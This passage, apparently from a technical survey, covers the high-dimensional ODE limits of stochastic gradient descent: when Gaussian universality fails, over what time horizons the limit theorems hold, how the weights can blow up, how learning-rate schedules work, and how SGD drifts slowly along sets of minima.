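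If the conjecture holds, the equations for SGD depend on the generator only through two matrices, the covariance of the inputs and the covariance between the inputs and the latent vector. One can estimate both by sampling and then solve the equations, which have one block per eigenvalue, as for correlated Gaussian inputs. Goldt and colleagues did this for image generators pre-trained on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, and the predicted test error matched single runs of SGD.

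They proved less than they conjectured. Their theorem covers generators with one layer and gives conditions on the student's weights under which the numbers are nearly Gaussian. It does not show that SGD maintains these conditions. For deeper generators, the evidence is numerical.

Gheissari and Jagannath prove the missing step for online SGD, but for simpler inputs. They show that the distribution of the hidden units' inputs approaches the one obtained by training on Gaussian data from the same initial weights. The result holds up to a small multiple of d log d steps, as long as the weights stay bounded. It also requires independent coordinates around each cluster centre, which images from a generator do not have, so it does not settle the conjecture for deep generators. Demir and Doğan describe another equivalence during training, for networks whose width is proportional to d, but it simplifies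 the covariance of quantities that are already exactly Gaussian, so it does not help with this problem.

### Phase retrieval from a coordinate axis

Without the spread condition, the theorem is false. Let every entry of v be 1/√d, and start phase retrieval at w = e₁, the unit vector along the first axis. The starting statistics are m = 1/√d, which tends to zero, and q = 1, as for a random start of length one. With Gaussian inputs, the two starts lead to the same limit. With inputs of ±1, the first axis is special, because S = 1 there. The rates of change of q at the start are:

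| Inputs | Population drift | Corrector | Total at c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | −8 | 48c | −5.6 |
| ±1 | 0 | 8c | +0.4 |

Under Gaussian inputs, q falls towards its settled value of 0.38, but under ±1 inputs it begins to rise because the student's output at e₁, which is x₁², equals 1 for every example. The average label is also 1, so shrinking w would not reduce the loss.

Gheissari and Jagannath prove that if μ₄ ≠ 3, the limits differ for every value of c except possibly one. At that value, the difference in the corrector could cancel the difference in the population drift. For ±1 inputs, the two differences cancel at c = 0.2, where the Gaussian equations have no settled length anyway.

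A Gaussian random initialization never looks like e₁ in high dimension, but a deliberately sparse one can. A sparse hidden vector v also causes trouble, because if v = e₁, then v·x is a single coordinate of the input, and no central limit theorem applies to it.

### Skewed inputs near a fixed point

The other failure occurs even when the weights are perfectly spread out. The central limit theorem has an error of order 1/√d, which vanishes in the ballistic limit. Near a fixed point, however, the relevant variable is m̃ = √d·m, and the factor of √d turns a drift of order 1/√d into one of order one.

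Suppose that the coordinates of x are skewed, with third moment μ₃ ≠ 0, and let every entry of v again be 1/√d. Then

E[(w·x)²(v·x)] = μ₃ Σ w_i² v_i = μ₃ q/√d

even if the overlap is zero. For Gaussian inputs this average is zero.

Gheissari and Jagannath use the target He₃ + He₂, the sum of the unnormalized Hermite polynomials z³ − 3z and z² − 1. Its information exponent is 2, so zero overlap is a fixed point. The target needs both parts because, with either one alone, the formula for dm/dt contains only products of even total degree in w·x and v·x, and the third moment has no effect at order 1/√d. Phase retrieval therefore does not have this problem.

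With both parts, adding up all the terms of order 1/√d gives

dm̃ = [(−3 + 30q − 45q²) m̃ + μ₃(−3 + 21q − 30q²)] dt + noise

The term with μ₃ is absent for Gaussian inputs. At c = 0.0175, q settles near 0.26, and the equation becomes

dm̃ = (1.7 m̃ + 0.4 μ₃) dt + 2.6 dB

With Gaussian inputs, the overlap is equally likely to escape in either direction. With exponential inputs shifted to mean zero, which have μ₃ = 2, about 62% of random starts escape towards positive overlaps. The growth rate is 1.7 in both cases, so the leading term of the escape time stays the same, but the direction and the random part of the delay change.

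The published proof has a flaw that this calculation avoids. In that proof, the hidden vector has a small length ρ to rule out cancellations, but when ρ ≠ 1 the cubic part of the target has a linear component, so zero overlap is in general no longer a fixed point. The proof's formula for the extra drift also omits terms of the same size as those it includes. The conclusion still holds for a hidden vector of length one.

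Gheissari and Jagannath expect fluctuations to depend on the input distribution in most models. Their example, though, requires a hidden vector v whose entries do not cancel. If the signs of its entries are random, Σ w_i² v_i and Σ v_i³ are only of order 1/d, and the extra drift disappears in the limit.

### What this means for escape times

The difference can be more serious when the information exponent k is 3 or more. At a random start, the signal moves the overlap at a rate of order d^(−(k−1)/2). For k = 2 this is 1/√d, the same order as the correction from skewness. For k = 3 it is only 1/d, so the correction can be much larger than the signal if the target mixes odd and even parts. The estimate of d² steps might then have the wrong power of d. The recovery guarantees of Bruna and colleagues for inputs without spherical symmetry only cover exponents up to 2.

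Even spherical symmetry does not guarantee the Gaussian behaviour near zero overlap. Bruna and colleagues consider inputs spread uniformly over a sphere of radius √d, whose coordinates are almost Gaussian, and keep w at length one. The natural counterpart of the fourth Hermite polynomial is a Gegenbauer polynomial of degree four. Gradient flow succeeds from any positive overlap with Gaussian inputs and the Hermite target, but with the sphere and the Gegenbauer target, zero overlap is a local minimum, and gradient flow has to start beyond a barrier at an overlap of √(3/(d + 4)). At d = 50 the barrier is at 0.24. A random start typically has an overlap of about 0.14, and only about one in ten lies beyond the barrier. From starts a constant factor above the typical overlap, SGD needs the same order of examples as in the Gaussian theory.

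SGD from a warm start may therefore follow the ODE closely in the ballistic phase on real inputs, even when the Gaussian estimate of the time to escape a random start is badly wrong. Checking that estimate requires running SGD on the real inputs from small overlaps, preferably at several values of d.

### Inputs with dependent coordinates

The most restrictive assumption is that the coordinates are independent. Gheissari and Jagannath call this structure essential to their arguments, but images violate it because neighbouring pixels are correlated. Suppose that x contains a term s·u, where s is a non-Gaussian random number and u is a fixed unit vector with small entries. The student's w·x then contains s(w·u). If training aligns w with u, this term remains non-Gaussian no matter how evenly w is spread across the coordinates. *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional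 Linear Factor Mixtures* (2024) finds this effect in classifiers trained on a fixed data set. The classifiers' outputs keep a component of order one along the informative factors, so the outputs are Gaussian only if those factors are.

Dependence can also make SGD concentrate the weights by itself. In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (2022), a fully connected two-layer network learns to classify translation-invariant inputs with non-Gaussian local structure. Its weight vectors become localized, each responding to a small patch of the input. On Gaussian inputs with the same covariances, they become combinations of waves that extend over the whole input. The existing equations fail while the localized weights are forming. Goldt and colleagues probably saw no such failure with realistic images because their labels came from a random teacher acting on the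 latent vector, so singling out a patch would do little to help the student fit them. *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (2025) derives effective equations for a single neuron in a similar setting, and these include the higher-order statistics that drive localization.

For real images, the Gaussian description seems most accurate early in training. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) compares training on CIFAR10 with training on simplified copies, including a mixture of ten Gaussians, one per class, each with its class's mean and covariance. The networks first learn the structure present in the simplified copies and only later use higher-order structure. *Learning Beyond the Gaussian Data* (2026) reports the same order of learning on synthetic data with adjustable higher moments.

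## How many steps the equations can be trusted for

The horizon of a limit theorem for SGD is the number of steps for which the theorem guarantees that SGD follows the limit. At the critical step size δ = c/d, the general theorems have horizons proportional to d, or at best to d log d. In the table, T is any fixed number, and a is a small constant that depends on the problem.

| Result | Steps covered | Error | Main restriction |
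|---|---|---|---|
| *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD*, Theorem 2.3 | Td/c | tends to 0, no rate | the limit must not reach infinity before time T |
| Collins-Woodfin and colleagues, Theorem 1.1 | Td | d^(−ε) for some ε > 0 | ends if the weights exceed a chosen length |
| The same paper, Corollary 1.2 | Td | order d^(−ε) for any ε < ½ | loss grows at most quadratically |
| The same paper, Remark 1.1 | a·d log d | order d^(−ε) for any ε < ½ | Lipschitz condition |
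| Gheissari and Jagannath, Theorem 1.4 | a·d log d | tends to 0, no rate | ends if the weights leave a ball of fixed radius |

The first row covers rescaled times up to T, and the next two cover times up to cT. The last row compares SGD on non-Gaussian data with SGD on Gaussian data, so it does not by itself show that either follows an ODE for that long.

The Lipschitz condition in Remark 1.1 requires a single constant to bound how fast G, the average squared gradient factor, and the derivatives of the population loss change with the covariances of w·x and v·x, however large the weights are. Linear regression satisfies this because these are all constant or linear in the covariances. Phase retrieval does not, because its G contains the cube of ‖w‖².

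If the limit stays finite, convergence on every fixed interval implies convergence up to some time that tends to infinity with d. But the 2022 theorem does not determine how fast that time grows, and the paper leaves limits on longer time scales to future work.

### Why the logarithm appears

Let U(t) be the statistics of SGD and u(t) the solution of the ODE du/dt = h(u). Apart from small errors, U satisfies the same equation with an added noise term. Subtracting the two equations gives

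|U(t) − u(t)| ≤ A + L ∫₀ᵗ |U(s) − u(s)| ds

Here A bounds the initial error plus the accumulated noise, and L is the Lipschitz constant of h, the largest factor by which h can magnify a difference between two inputs. Grönwall's inequality turns this into

|U(t) − u(t)| ≤ A e^(Lt)

In high dimension, A is typically of order 1/√d, so the bound stays small only while t is below (log d)/(2L), which is d log d/(2cL) steps. The bound of Arnaboldi and colleagues, e^(Ct)√δ, has the same form.

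For d = 10,000, A = 0.01 and L = 4, the bound passes 0.1 when e^(4t) = 10, at t ≈ 0.58, and passes 1 at t ≈ 1.15. With c = 1, these times correspond to about 5,800 and 11,500 steps. Increasing d a hundredfold, to 1,000,000, only doubles the guaranteed time, with the bound passing 0.1 at t ≈ 1.15.

### Stable and unstable fixed points

The Lipschitz constant measures how strongly h responds to a difference, but it doesn't measure whether that response makes the difference grow or shrink. Near a stable fixed point, the difference shrinks. For example, du/dt = −4u has L = 4. An initial error of 0.01 shrinks to 0.01·e^(−4t), while Grönwall's inequality allows it to grow to 0.01·e^(4t), which is almost five million at t = 5. SGD noise keeps adding small errors, but the drift shrinks them at rate 4, so the total error stays of order 1/√d.

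For du/dt = +4u, the constant L is the same and the bound is exact. Two solutions that start at 0 and 0.01 are 0.1 apart at t ≈ 0.58. Therefore, no argument that uses only the Lipschitz constant can give a longer horizon. The same thing happens at a random start, where the limiting ODE keeps the overlap at zero but SGD moves away from zero after a time of order log d.

Most runs of interest pass from an unstable region to a stable one. When a single statistic obeys du/dt = f(u), one can compute exactly how a small error changes along the way. The error grows at rate f′(u), and by the chain rule f(u(t)) grows at the same rate. A small initial error is therefore multiplied by

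f(u(t)) / f(u(0))

In the spiked matrix model with λ = 1.2, c = 1 and r² = 1, the overlap obeys dm/dt = 4m(0.2 − m²). From a warm start at m = 0.1, a small initial error grows by a factor of at most 1.8, and by t = 5 it has shrunk to 0.03 times its original size. Grönwall's inequality with L = 1.6, the Lipschitz constant between zero and the final overlap, only bounds the factor at t = 5 by about 3,000. From m = 0.01 the factor reaches 17, so an error as large as the starting overlap grows to about 0.17. The equations are therefore much more reliable after a warm start than after a random one, even though the general theorems give the same time horizon for both.

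Proving that the limiting process converges does not by itself extend the time over which it is known to approximate SGD. For diagonal linear networks, García Malaxechebarría and colleagues prove that the loss under homogenized SGD decays exponentially for all t ≥ 0, with probability as close to 1 as desired, given a particular starting point and a small enough learning rate. However, they compare homogenized SGD with SGD only over a fixed time interval. Together, the two results show that SGD brings the loss below any chosen positive level if d is large enough, but not that the loss stays there.

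Some proofs avoid the horizon by not comparing SGD with a solution of the equations. Dai and Bruna cover a rescaled time of order log d this way for their two-layer target. They only need a lower bound on how much the sum of the two overlaps grows at each step. Their small step size keeps the accumulated noise in an overlap at about 1/√d, the overlap's initial size.

### When the weights blow up

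A theorem can also stop applying because the weights leave the bounded region where its estimates hold. Gheissari and Jagannath note that in their general setting this can happen within order d steps.

Collins-Woodfin and colleagues give a growth condition that prevents the limit from reaching infinity in finite time. Write r for the pair (w·x, v·x), and suppose that for some constant K the loss satisfies

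|ψ(r) − ψ(r′)| ≤ K |r − r′| (1 + |r| + |r′|)

The loss then grows at most quadratically and its derivative at most linearly. In the equation for q = ‖w‖², both the gradient-flow term and the heating term are at most a constant times 1 + q. It follows that dq/dt ≤ C(1 + q), and therefore

1 + q(t) ≤ (1 + q(0)) e^(Ct)

The condition allows exponential growth. Linear regression with c = 3 and no label noise satisfies it, and the error grows like e^t. For this example, the equations remain accurate on every fixed interval and correctly predict that training diverges.

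In phase retrieval the heating term contains 60cq³. When this cubic term dominates, q reaches infinity after a further time of about 1/(120cq²), so each doubling of q cuts the remaining time to a quarter. SGD itself cannot reach infinity in finitely many steps, but its weights can still grow extremely fast. For large weights the update is w⁺ ≈ −2δ(w·x)³x, so once q exceeds about √d/(2c), each step roughly cubes the length of w, up to a constant factor. At d = 10,000 and c = 1 this happens from q ≈ 50, and floating-point numbers overflow within a few more steps.

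To keep the weights bounded for longer than order d steps, Gheissari and Jagannath suggest a stronger growth condition together with a ridge penalty. Logistic regression on centred isotropic Gaussian inputs shows how this works. The derivative of the loss with respect to w·x is at most 1 in absolute value, so with a penalty Λ‖w‖²,

dq/dt ≤ 2√q + c − 4Λq

The last term dominates when q is large. With Λ = 0.1 and c = 1, the right-hand side is negative for q above 30, so a solution that starts below 30 stays below 30.

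### Linear regression for all times

For linear regression with isotropic Gaussian inputs, one can follow the expected error exactly at every step. Let e = w − v and R = ‖e‖², and let ε be label noise of variance σ². The prediction error is e·x − ε, so one step gives

e⁺ = e − δ(e·x − ε)x

Taking the squared length,

R⁺ = R − 2δ(e·x − ε)(e·x) + δ²(e·x − ε)²‖x‖²

Now average over the new example. The mean of (e·x)² is R. The mean of (e·x)²‖x‖² is (d + 2)R, because the coordinate of x along e contributes a fourth moment of 3 and each of the other d − 1 coordinates contributes 1. The mean of ε²‖x‖² is dσ², and terms with a single factor ε average to zero. With δ = c/d this gives

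E[R⁺] = ρ E[R] + c²σ²/d, where ρ = 1 − c(2 − c)/d + 2c²/d²

No approximation has entered. The right-hand side is linear in R, so the expected error after n steps follows from the starting error R₀ alone:

E[Rₙ] = R∞ + ρⁿ(R₀ − R∞), where R∞ = cσ²/(2 − c − 2c/d)

As d grows, R∞ tends to cσ²/(2 − c), the noise floor of the ODE. The leading correction is 2c²σ²/((2 − c)²d). It is small except near the stability limit, which for finite d is c = 2d/(d + 2) instead of 2. The table gives the exact noise floor as a multiple of σ².

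| c | d = 10 | d = 100 | d = 1,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.357 | 0.336 | 0.334 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.020 | 1.002 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 7.5 | 3.19 | 3.02 | 3 |
| 1.9 | diverges | 30.6 | 19.8 | 19 |

The error in the decay toward the floor is also of order 1/d at all times. For c = 1, ρⁿ exceeds e^(−t) by about 1.5t·e^(−t)/d. This gap peaks at 0.55/d when t = 1, then decays. Without label noise, however, the relative error keeps growing. At t = d the exact expectation is about e^1.5 ≈ 4.5 times the ODE's value, but by then both are of order e^(−d).

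These formulas describe the average over runs. With c = 1, Gaussian label noise and large d, R in a single run at any given late time fluctuates around the floor with a standard deviation of about σ²√(2/d), or 1.4% of the floor at d = 10,000. Rare large deviations eventually occur, so this standard deviation does not limit the largest deviation over an unlimited time.

The same algebra shows that the effect of SGD's starting weights fades. Suppose two runs use the same examples but start from different weights. Their label noise cancels in the difference D = w − w′, and each step multiplies the expected squared length of D by exactly ρ. Li, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for High-Dimensional Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove a contraction of this kind, called geometric-moment contraction, for high-dimensional SGD with a constant learning rate, and deduce that the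 distribution of the weights settles to a stationary one. Showing that an ODE remains accurate up to that point also requires a contraction rate, in rescaled time, that does not vanish as d grows.

### Uniform-in-time approximation in fixed dimension

When d is fixed and the step size δ tends to zero, there is an approximation that holds for all times without requiring a linear model. Li and Wang (2022), in *On uniform-in-time diffusion approximation for stochastic gradient descent*, compare SGD with the SDE

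dW = −∇(Φ + (δ/4)‖∇Φ‖²) dt + √(δV) dB

where V is the covariance of the gradient noise, modified far from the origin so that the solution stays bounded. The extra term in the drift corrects for the finite length of each step. For a smooth function of the weights, the expected values under SGD and the SDE differ by at most Cδ², with the same C for every number of steps. The comparison concerns averages over runs and does not match individual paths.

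The main assumption is that the population loss is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature is at least some positive constant in every direction. The loss on a single example need not be convex, but its gradient must point outwards far from the origin, so that a gradient step moves the weights back towards the origin. In any bounded region, a single bound on the size of the gradient must hold for all examples.

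Each step introduces an error of order δ³. With convexity, the effect of this error on later expectations decays like e^(−βs) after a time s, for some β > 0, so the errors from all past steps add up to about δ²/β, however long training lasts. Without convexity, the effect may grow like e^(αs), and the sum up to time t is of order δ²e^(αt). For this case, Li and Wang state an error of order δ² up to a time b log(1/δ), for some constant b > 0, but their argument gives δ^(2 − αb), which is slightly larger but still tends to zero if b is small. The logarithmic barrier therefore also appears in fixed dimension, with 1/δ in place of d.

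The theorem does not apply to δ = c/d, because C may depend on d in an unknown way. Gaussian inputs also violate the bound on the gradients. Still, linear regression suggests that the SDE can remain accurate. With the original V, Itô's formula shows that E[R] under the SDE satisfies the high-dimensional ODE exactly for every d. When c < 2, the error of that ODE is of order 1/d at all times. A proof for other convex losses would need to show that C grows more slowly than d².

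### Wide networks beyond logarithmic time

Theorists usually describe a wide two-layer network by the distribution of its hidden units. As the width p tends to infinity, each unit moves as if it responded only to this distribution, so units that start independent remain nearly independent. This is called propagation of chaos. De Bortoli, Durmus and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Propagation of Chaos for SGD in Wide Neural Networks*, prove a version for a continuous-time model of SGD. Under the standard scaling, with a step size that does not grow with p, the expected squared distance between a unit's path and its infinite-width counterpart is at most C_T/p up to time T.

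Grönwall's inequality gives a constant C_T that is exponential in the training time T, so the width has to grow exponentially with T. A polynomial width is therefore enough only for times up to order log d. Adding Gaussian noise to the updates can remove this exponential dependence on T, but the known conditions for this make the training time itself exponential.

Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025), in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*, prove an error bound that is polynomial in d and t. The ratio f(u(t))/f(u(0)) explains why this is possible. For a target with information exponent k, the overlap m of a single unit starts growing roughly as dm/dt = m^(k−1), so a small error grows by the factor

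(m(t)/m(0))^(k−1)

From a random start, an error grows by a factor of at most about d^((k−1)/2), which is a million when k = 4 and d = 10,000. The escape takes a time of order d^((k−2)/2) = 10,000, over which Grönwall's inequality with L = 1 would give a factor of e^10,000. The actual factor is much smaller because the local growth rate is high only while the unit is moving fast, which does not last long.

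The units also influence one another. An error amplified in one unit could spread to another that is still near zero overlap and be amplified again, and a chain of such transfers could still produce exponential growth. The theorem therefore assumes stability, meaning that an error in one unit grows by at most a polynomial factor and that its average effect on units still far from the teacher's vectors is at most of order 1/T, where T is the training time. It also assumes that errors shrink near each teacher vector, at a rate at least proportional to the square root of the current loss. The teacher's vectors must be interchangeable under the symmetries of the problem, and either their number or the dimension they span must stay fixed as d grows. The second option also requires a polynomial activation. Glasgow and colleagues do not think that all these conditions are necessary.

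They verify the assumptions for a single-index target of exponent k ≥ 4. The student's activation equals the target function, which must be an even polynomial with no negative Hermite coefficients. The proof requires at least d^(13k) hidden units and d^(11k) training examples. Polynomial width is therefore enough in principle, but the bound is too large to use in practice, since k = 4 and d = 10 already require 10^52 units. Training is by gradient flow on a fixed data set, with every weight vector kept at length one, so the result does not cover the gradient noise from individual steps or extend the horizons for online SGD in the first table.

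### Testing a horizon by simulation

For a particular model, simulation can often justify trusting the equations for more steps than the theorems guarantee. The checks below distinguish the ways the equations can fail.

1. **Test the code on linear regression.** With d = 100, c = 1 and no label noise, the average of R after 100 steps should be 0.3735 times its starting value, compared with 0.3679 for the ODE. Reproducing the difference takes many thousands of runs, but a factor of two in the learning rate or the time scale shows up at once.
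2. **Vary only the dimension.** Use values such as d = 250, 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 with the same c, the same starting statistics and at least 50 runs each. Every step needs a fresh example.
3. **Start the ODE from each run's measured statistics.** Then repeat the comparison with the limiting values. If only the second comparison fails, the cause is the initial error.
4. **Check the error at a fixed time.** In a single run it should roughly halve each time d is multiplied by four. If it levels off at a positive value, the equations contain a mistake or the list of statistics does not close for these data, and a larger d will not help.
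5. **Plot the horizon against log d.** Choose a tolerance, such as 0.1, and record when 10% of the runs have exceeded it. Near an unstable fixed point with growth rate μ, the points should approach a line of slope 1/(2μ), so multiplying d by four adds about 0.69/μ units of t. If larger dimensions stay within the tolerance for the whole simulation, the errors are probably contracting. A horizon that does not move with d suggests a blow-up or a failure of closure.
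6. **Predict the growth of errors from the ODE.** Solve it from two starting points 1/√d apart and track the distance between the solutions, repeating this for each direction in which the statistics can differ. If SGD's error grows much faster than this, noise along the way or a missing statistic is responsible.
7. **Record the largest ‖w‖² in every run, and keep the runs that diverge.** An average over the surviving runs can agree with the ODE even when a substantial fraction has blown up.
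8. **Do not extend the conclusion past the longest simulated time.** Fifty runs without a failure still allow a failure probability of about 6% per run, at 95% confidence, and over a longer time the probability can be higher.

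## Training long after the equations have settled

Once a solution of the ballistic limit reaches a stable fixed point, it stays there. But SGD keeps fluctuating around that point by amounts of order 1/√d, and over far more than d steps these fluctuations can change the outcome. Lowering the step size during training can also move the fixed point.

### Lowering the step size

With a constant c, linear regression with label noise of variance σ² stalls at R = cσ²/(2 − c). To get below this, c has to fall during training. Rescaled time t is then an awkward clock, because later steps add less to it, so let s be the number of steps divided by d. One unit of s adds c units to t, and the equation for R becomes

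dR/ds = −(2c − c²)R + c²σ²

Take c = 1/s from s = 1 onwards, which means that step n has size δ = 1/n. Multiplying the equation by s²e^(1/s) turns it into

d(s²e^(1/s)R)/ds = σ²e^(1/s)

For large s the factor e^(1/s) is close to 1, so

R ≈ σ²/s = σ²d/n

Ten times as much data now reduces the error tenfold. Ordinary least squares, which uses all n examples at once, has an expected error of σ²d/(n − d − 1). At large n, the error with this schedule is almost as low, even though each example is used only once.

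How fast the error decays depends on the constant k in the schedule c = k/s. If k > ½, the error approaches k²σ²/((2k − 1)s), which is smallest at k = 1. If k < ½, the initial error decays only like s^(−2k), which is slower than 1/s.

The best schedule minimizes the right-hand side of the equation at every moment, which gives c = R/(R + σ²). The table compares four choices, all starting from R = σ² at s = 1, with errors in units of σ².

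| Examples | c = 1 | c = 0.1 | c = 1/s | Best schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10d | 1 | 0.22 | 0.132 | 0.126 |
| 100d | 1 | 0.053 | 0.0106 | 0.0105 |
| 1,000d | 1 | 0.053 | 0.00101 | 0.00101 |

If a run has already settled at its noise floor, the best schedule halves the learning rate at once and then lowers it smoothly, because putting R = cσ²/(2 − c) into the formula gives exactly c/2. *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (2025) derives the same halving in a toy model of a valley in the loss, after which the learning rate falls in proportion to 1/(1 + t/t_h) for a constant t_h. The time needed to decay to a given final rate has an upper bound that does not depend on the rate before the decay.

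Minimizing the error greedily is optimal here because the single number R describes the whole state. Collins-Woodfin, Seroussi and colleagues (2024), in *The High Line*, derive equations for the error and the learning rate together when the rate adapts during training. They find that with correlated inputs, choosing the rate greedily at each step can be arbitrarily slower than using the best fixed rate. For networks, *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (2025) optimizes the whole learning-rate schedule by treating the rate as a control variable in the equations for the overlaps, again over a number of steps proportional to d.

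### Which limit comes first

The derivation of σ²/s takes d to infinity first, then s. A real run has a fixed d and a growing number of steps, which is the opposite order. Swapping the two limits requires an error bound that stays small compared with σ²/s at all times. An error that tends to zero on each fixed interval is not enough, because the prediction σ²/s also tends to zero as s grows.

The general theorems do not provide such a bound. García Malaxechebarría and colleagues allow a step-size schedule, but only on a fixed interval. Arnaboldi and colleagues assume a constant step size, and their bound grows exponentially in t. Under the schedule 1/s, t grows like log s, so a bound of this kind would grow like a power of s. With a Lipschitz constant of 2, an initial error of 1/√d could grow to s²/√d. For σ = 1, s²/√d exceeds the predicted error 1/s once s passes d^(1/6), which is 10 for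 a million coordinates.

For isotropic regression one can do much better, because the expected error obeys an exact recursion. With δ = 1/n it reads

n² E[Rₙ] = ((n − 1)² + d + 1) E[Rₙ₋₁] + dσ²

Starting from n = d, its solution differs from that of the ODE by a relative error of order 1/d at every later step. The relative error stays this small because an error made at s₁ shrinks by a factor of (s₁/s)² by time s, while the prediction shrinks only by s₁/s. The limits can therefore be exchanged. In other models, one would have to prove a similar contraction and that SGD stays close to the solution as the step size falls.

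### When to start lowering it

In the spiked matrix model, a falling step size removes most of the cost of the gradient noise. Near the informative fixed point m² is close to λ, and the squared length r² of the orthogonal part obeys

dr²/ds = −8λc(r² − c)

With c = k/s, r² approaches 8λk²/((8λk − 1)s) if 8λk > 1. The best choice is k = 1/(4λ), for which the squared cosine between w and v is about

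1 − 1/(2λ²s) = 1 − d/(2λ²n)

This matches the accuracy of the leading eigenvector of the average of all n examples.

But this schedule is slow from a random start. A small overlap grows at a relative rate of at most 4λc = 1/s, so it grows at most in proportion to s. Getting from 1/√d to order one therefore takes s of order at least √d, or at least order d^(3/2) examples. A constant c below λ takes order d log d. At d = 10,000, the schedule needs about a million examples instead of tens of thousands.

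*Optimal learning rate schedules in high-dimensional non-convex optimization problems* (2022) reaches the same conclusion for models in which a signal must be recovered from noise. The learning rate should stay large during the search and start to decay only once the weights reach the convex region around the solution. In problems with no such region, the best decay is slower than 1/t, with an exponent of about 0.4 to 0.5 in the cases the paper considers.

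### Slow drift along a set of fixed points

Fixed points are often not isolated. Huang and Deng (2027), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, review evidence that the best solutions of heavily overparameterized networks form connected sets, partly because of symmetries such as rescaling the weights of one layer against those of the next. The ballistic drift is zero on such a set, so nothing pulls SGD back when noise moves it along the set.

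If one step moves a statistic sideways by a random amount of order δ, then n steps move it by order δ√n. The total movement reaches order one when n is about 1/δ² = d²/c², which corresponds to t of order d. Terms of order 1/d in the drift, which the ballistic limit drops, also add up to order one over this time. A limit theorem for this motion has to rescale time as well as the statistics. *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD* mentions this possibility in a footnote and leaves it to future work.

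A spiked matrix with two equally strong hidden directions gives a case that one can work out. Let each example be λ(v₁v₁ᵀ + v₂v₂ᵀ) plus noise, with v₁ and v₂ orthogonal, and let SGD fit it with wwᵀ as before. The two overlaps settle on the circle m₁² + m₂² = λ − c. Every point on the circle has the same loss, and by symmetry there is no drift along it. The gradient noise along the circle has variance 8λ per step before multiplication by δ², so after n steps the angle has moved by a random amount with variance

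8λc²n / ((λ − c)d²)

For λ = 1.2 and c = 1, this variance reaches 1 after d²/48 steps. At d = 1,500 that is about 47,000 steps, or 31 units of t, so the "slow" motion can be fairly quick at moderate dimensions. With c = 0.1, the variance takes about 11d² steps to reach 1, or 26 million at the same d.

### Why the quarter-circle is harder to leave

A bad run of the two-cluster classifier settles on the quarter-circle a₁² + a₂² = C, where both units respond to the same cluster. It can reach a good classifier only by moving along this arc to one of its ends. The estimate that this takes d² steps assumes there is noise along the arc. Without noise in the clusters, there is no noise along the arc, so the run cannot reach either end.

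The remaining noise can be calculated from one step of SGD at a point on the arc. With probability ½ the example comes from the cluster that both units detect, and otherwise it comes from the one that neither detects. The first case changes a_i by +δαa_i and the second by −δαa_i, where α is the strength of the penalty, and m_i changes by the same amounts. The same random draw therefore determines the changes in all four numbers. After magnification by √d, the noise matrix for c = 1 has entries α²a_ia_j, so it has rank one, and the noise acts only along the radius of the circle. The noise in each unit is proportional to that unit's output weight, so it vanishes at the end of the arc where that weight would have to cross zero.

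A diffusion is called degenerate if its noise vanishes in some directions or at some points, and standard estimates of how fast a diffusion spreads through its surroundings do not apply to it. Here the radius settles into small fluctuations with standard deviation √(α/(4(1 − 2α)))/√d, which is 0.011 for α = 0.1 and d = 250. The published equation has a plus sign in front of the term that pulls the radius back, but linearizing the ODE gives a minus sign, without which the fluctuations would grow instead of staying small. In the corresponding XOR problem, with two pairs of units and each pair on its own arc, the noise has rank two, with one radial direction for each pair.

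According to the 2022 paper, crossing is possible with cluster noise but takes much longer than the ballistic phase. The paper's simulations with d = 500 stop at 50,000 steps, a fifth of d², so they do not show how long crossing takes.

There is reason to think that d² steps is too optimistic even with cluster noise. Suppose that w₁ = a₁u and w₂ = a₂u for a common vector u and positive a₁ and a₂. Substituting this in the SGD update shows that a step multiplies both output weights by the same factor,

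1 − δα − δ(S − y) max(u·x, 0)

where S is the network's output probability and y the label. It also changes both weight vectors so that they still have a common u. This holds for any noise level and any dimension, so the ratio a₁/a₂, which determines the position on the arc, never changes.

The units are not exactly parallel when SGD starts, but as long as both respond to the same examples, each step applies the same linear map to (a₁, w₁) and (a₂, w₂). For small cluster noise, the difference between w₁/a₁ and w₂/a₂ then decays at a rate of about α. Only an example that activates just one of the units can restart the motion. Such examples are very rare from the start if the clusters are tight, and they become rarer as the units become more parallel. The crossing time is unknown. Restarting the run or adding units is a better option than waiting.

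### Katzenberger's theorem

A rigorous theory of slow motion along sets of minima exists when the number of weights is fixed. It rests on Katzenberger's 1991 theorem about random processes that a strong drift holds close to a surface. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, adapt it to SGD with a small step size η. They assume that the minima form a smooth surface, that the loss curves upwards in every direction off the surface, and that gradient flow from nearby points ends on it. They prove that, as η tends to zero, the weights after T/η² steps converge in distribution to the value at time T of a diffusion on the surface.

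The main tool is a map Π that sends each weight vector to the point where gradient flow from it would end. Gradient flow does not change Π, so the strong pull towards the surface disappears from the equation for Π(w), leaving only the noise along the surface and a second-order term from Itô's formula. The second-order term arises because SGD fluctuates by about √η across the surface, and if the valley is narrower on one side, these fluctuations push the weights slightly towards the wider side. The push is of order η² per step, so it takes about 1/η² steps to have an effect.

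For least squares with random noise added to the labels at each step, there is no noise along the surface, so the slow motion is deterministic. It reduces the trace of the Hessian, a measure of how sharply the loss curves. In a linear model whose coefficients are differences of squared weights, this drift leads SGD to sparse solutions. If κ of the d coefficients are nonzero, SGD with this label noise can recover them from order κ log d examples, while gradient descent from a large initialization needs order d. *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection* (2024) applies Katzenberger's theorem to other kinds of added noise, and *The Marginal Value of Momentum for Small Learning Rate SGD* (2023) applies it to SGD with momentum.

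The theorem keeps the dimension fixed while η tends to zero, so it does not justify substituting η = c/d into T/η², although the result, Td²/c² steps, agrees with the estimate above. Even in the sparse example, where d appears in the result, the step size must be below a threshold that may depend on d in an unknown way. The proof also requires the weights to approach the surface of minima. At the critical step size, fluctuations of variance about η in each of d directions keep the weights at a distance of order √c from that surface.

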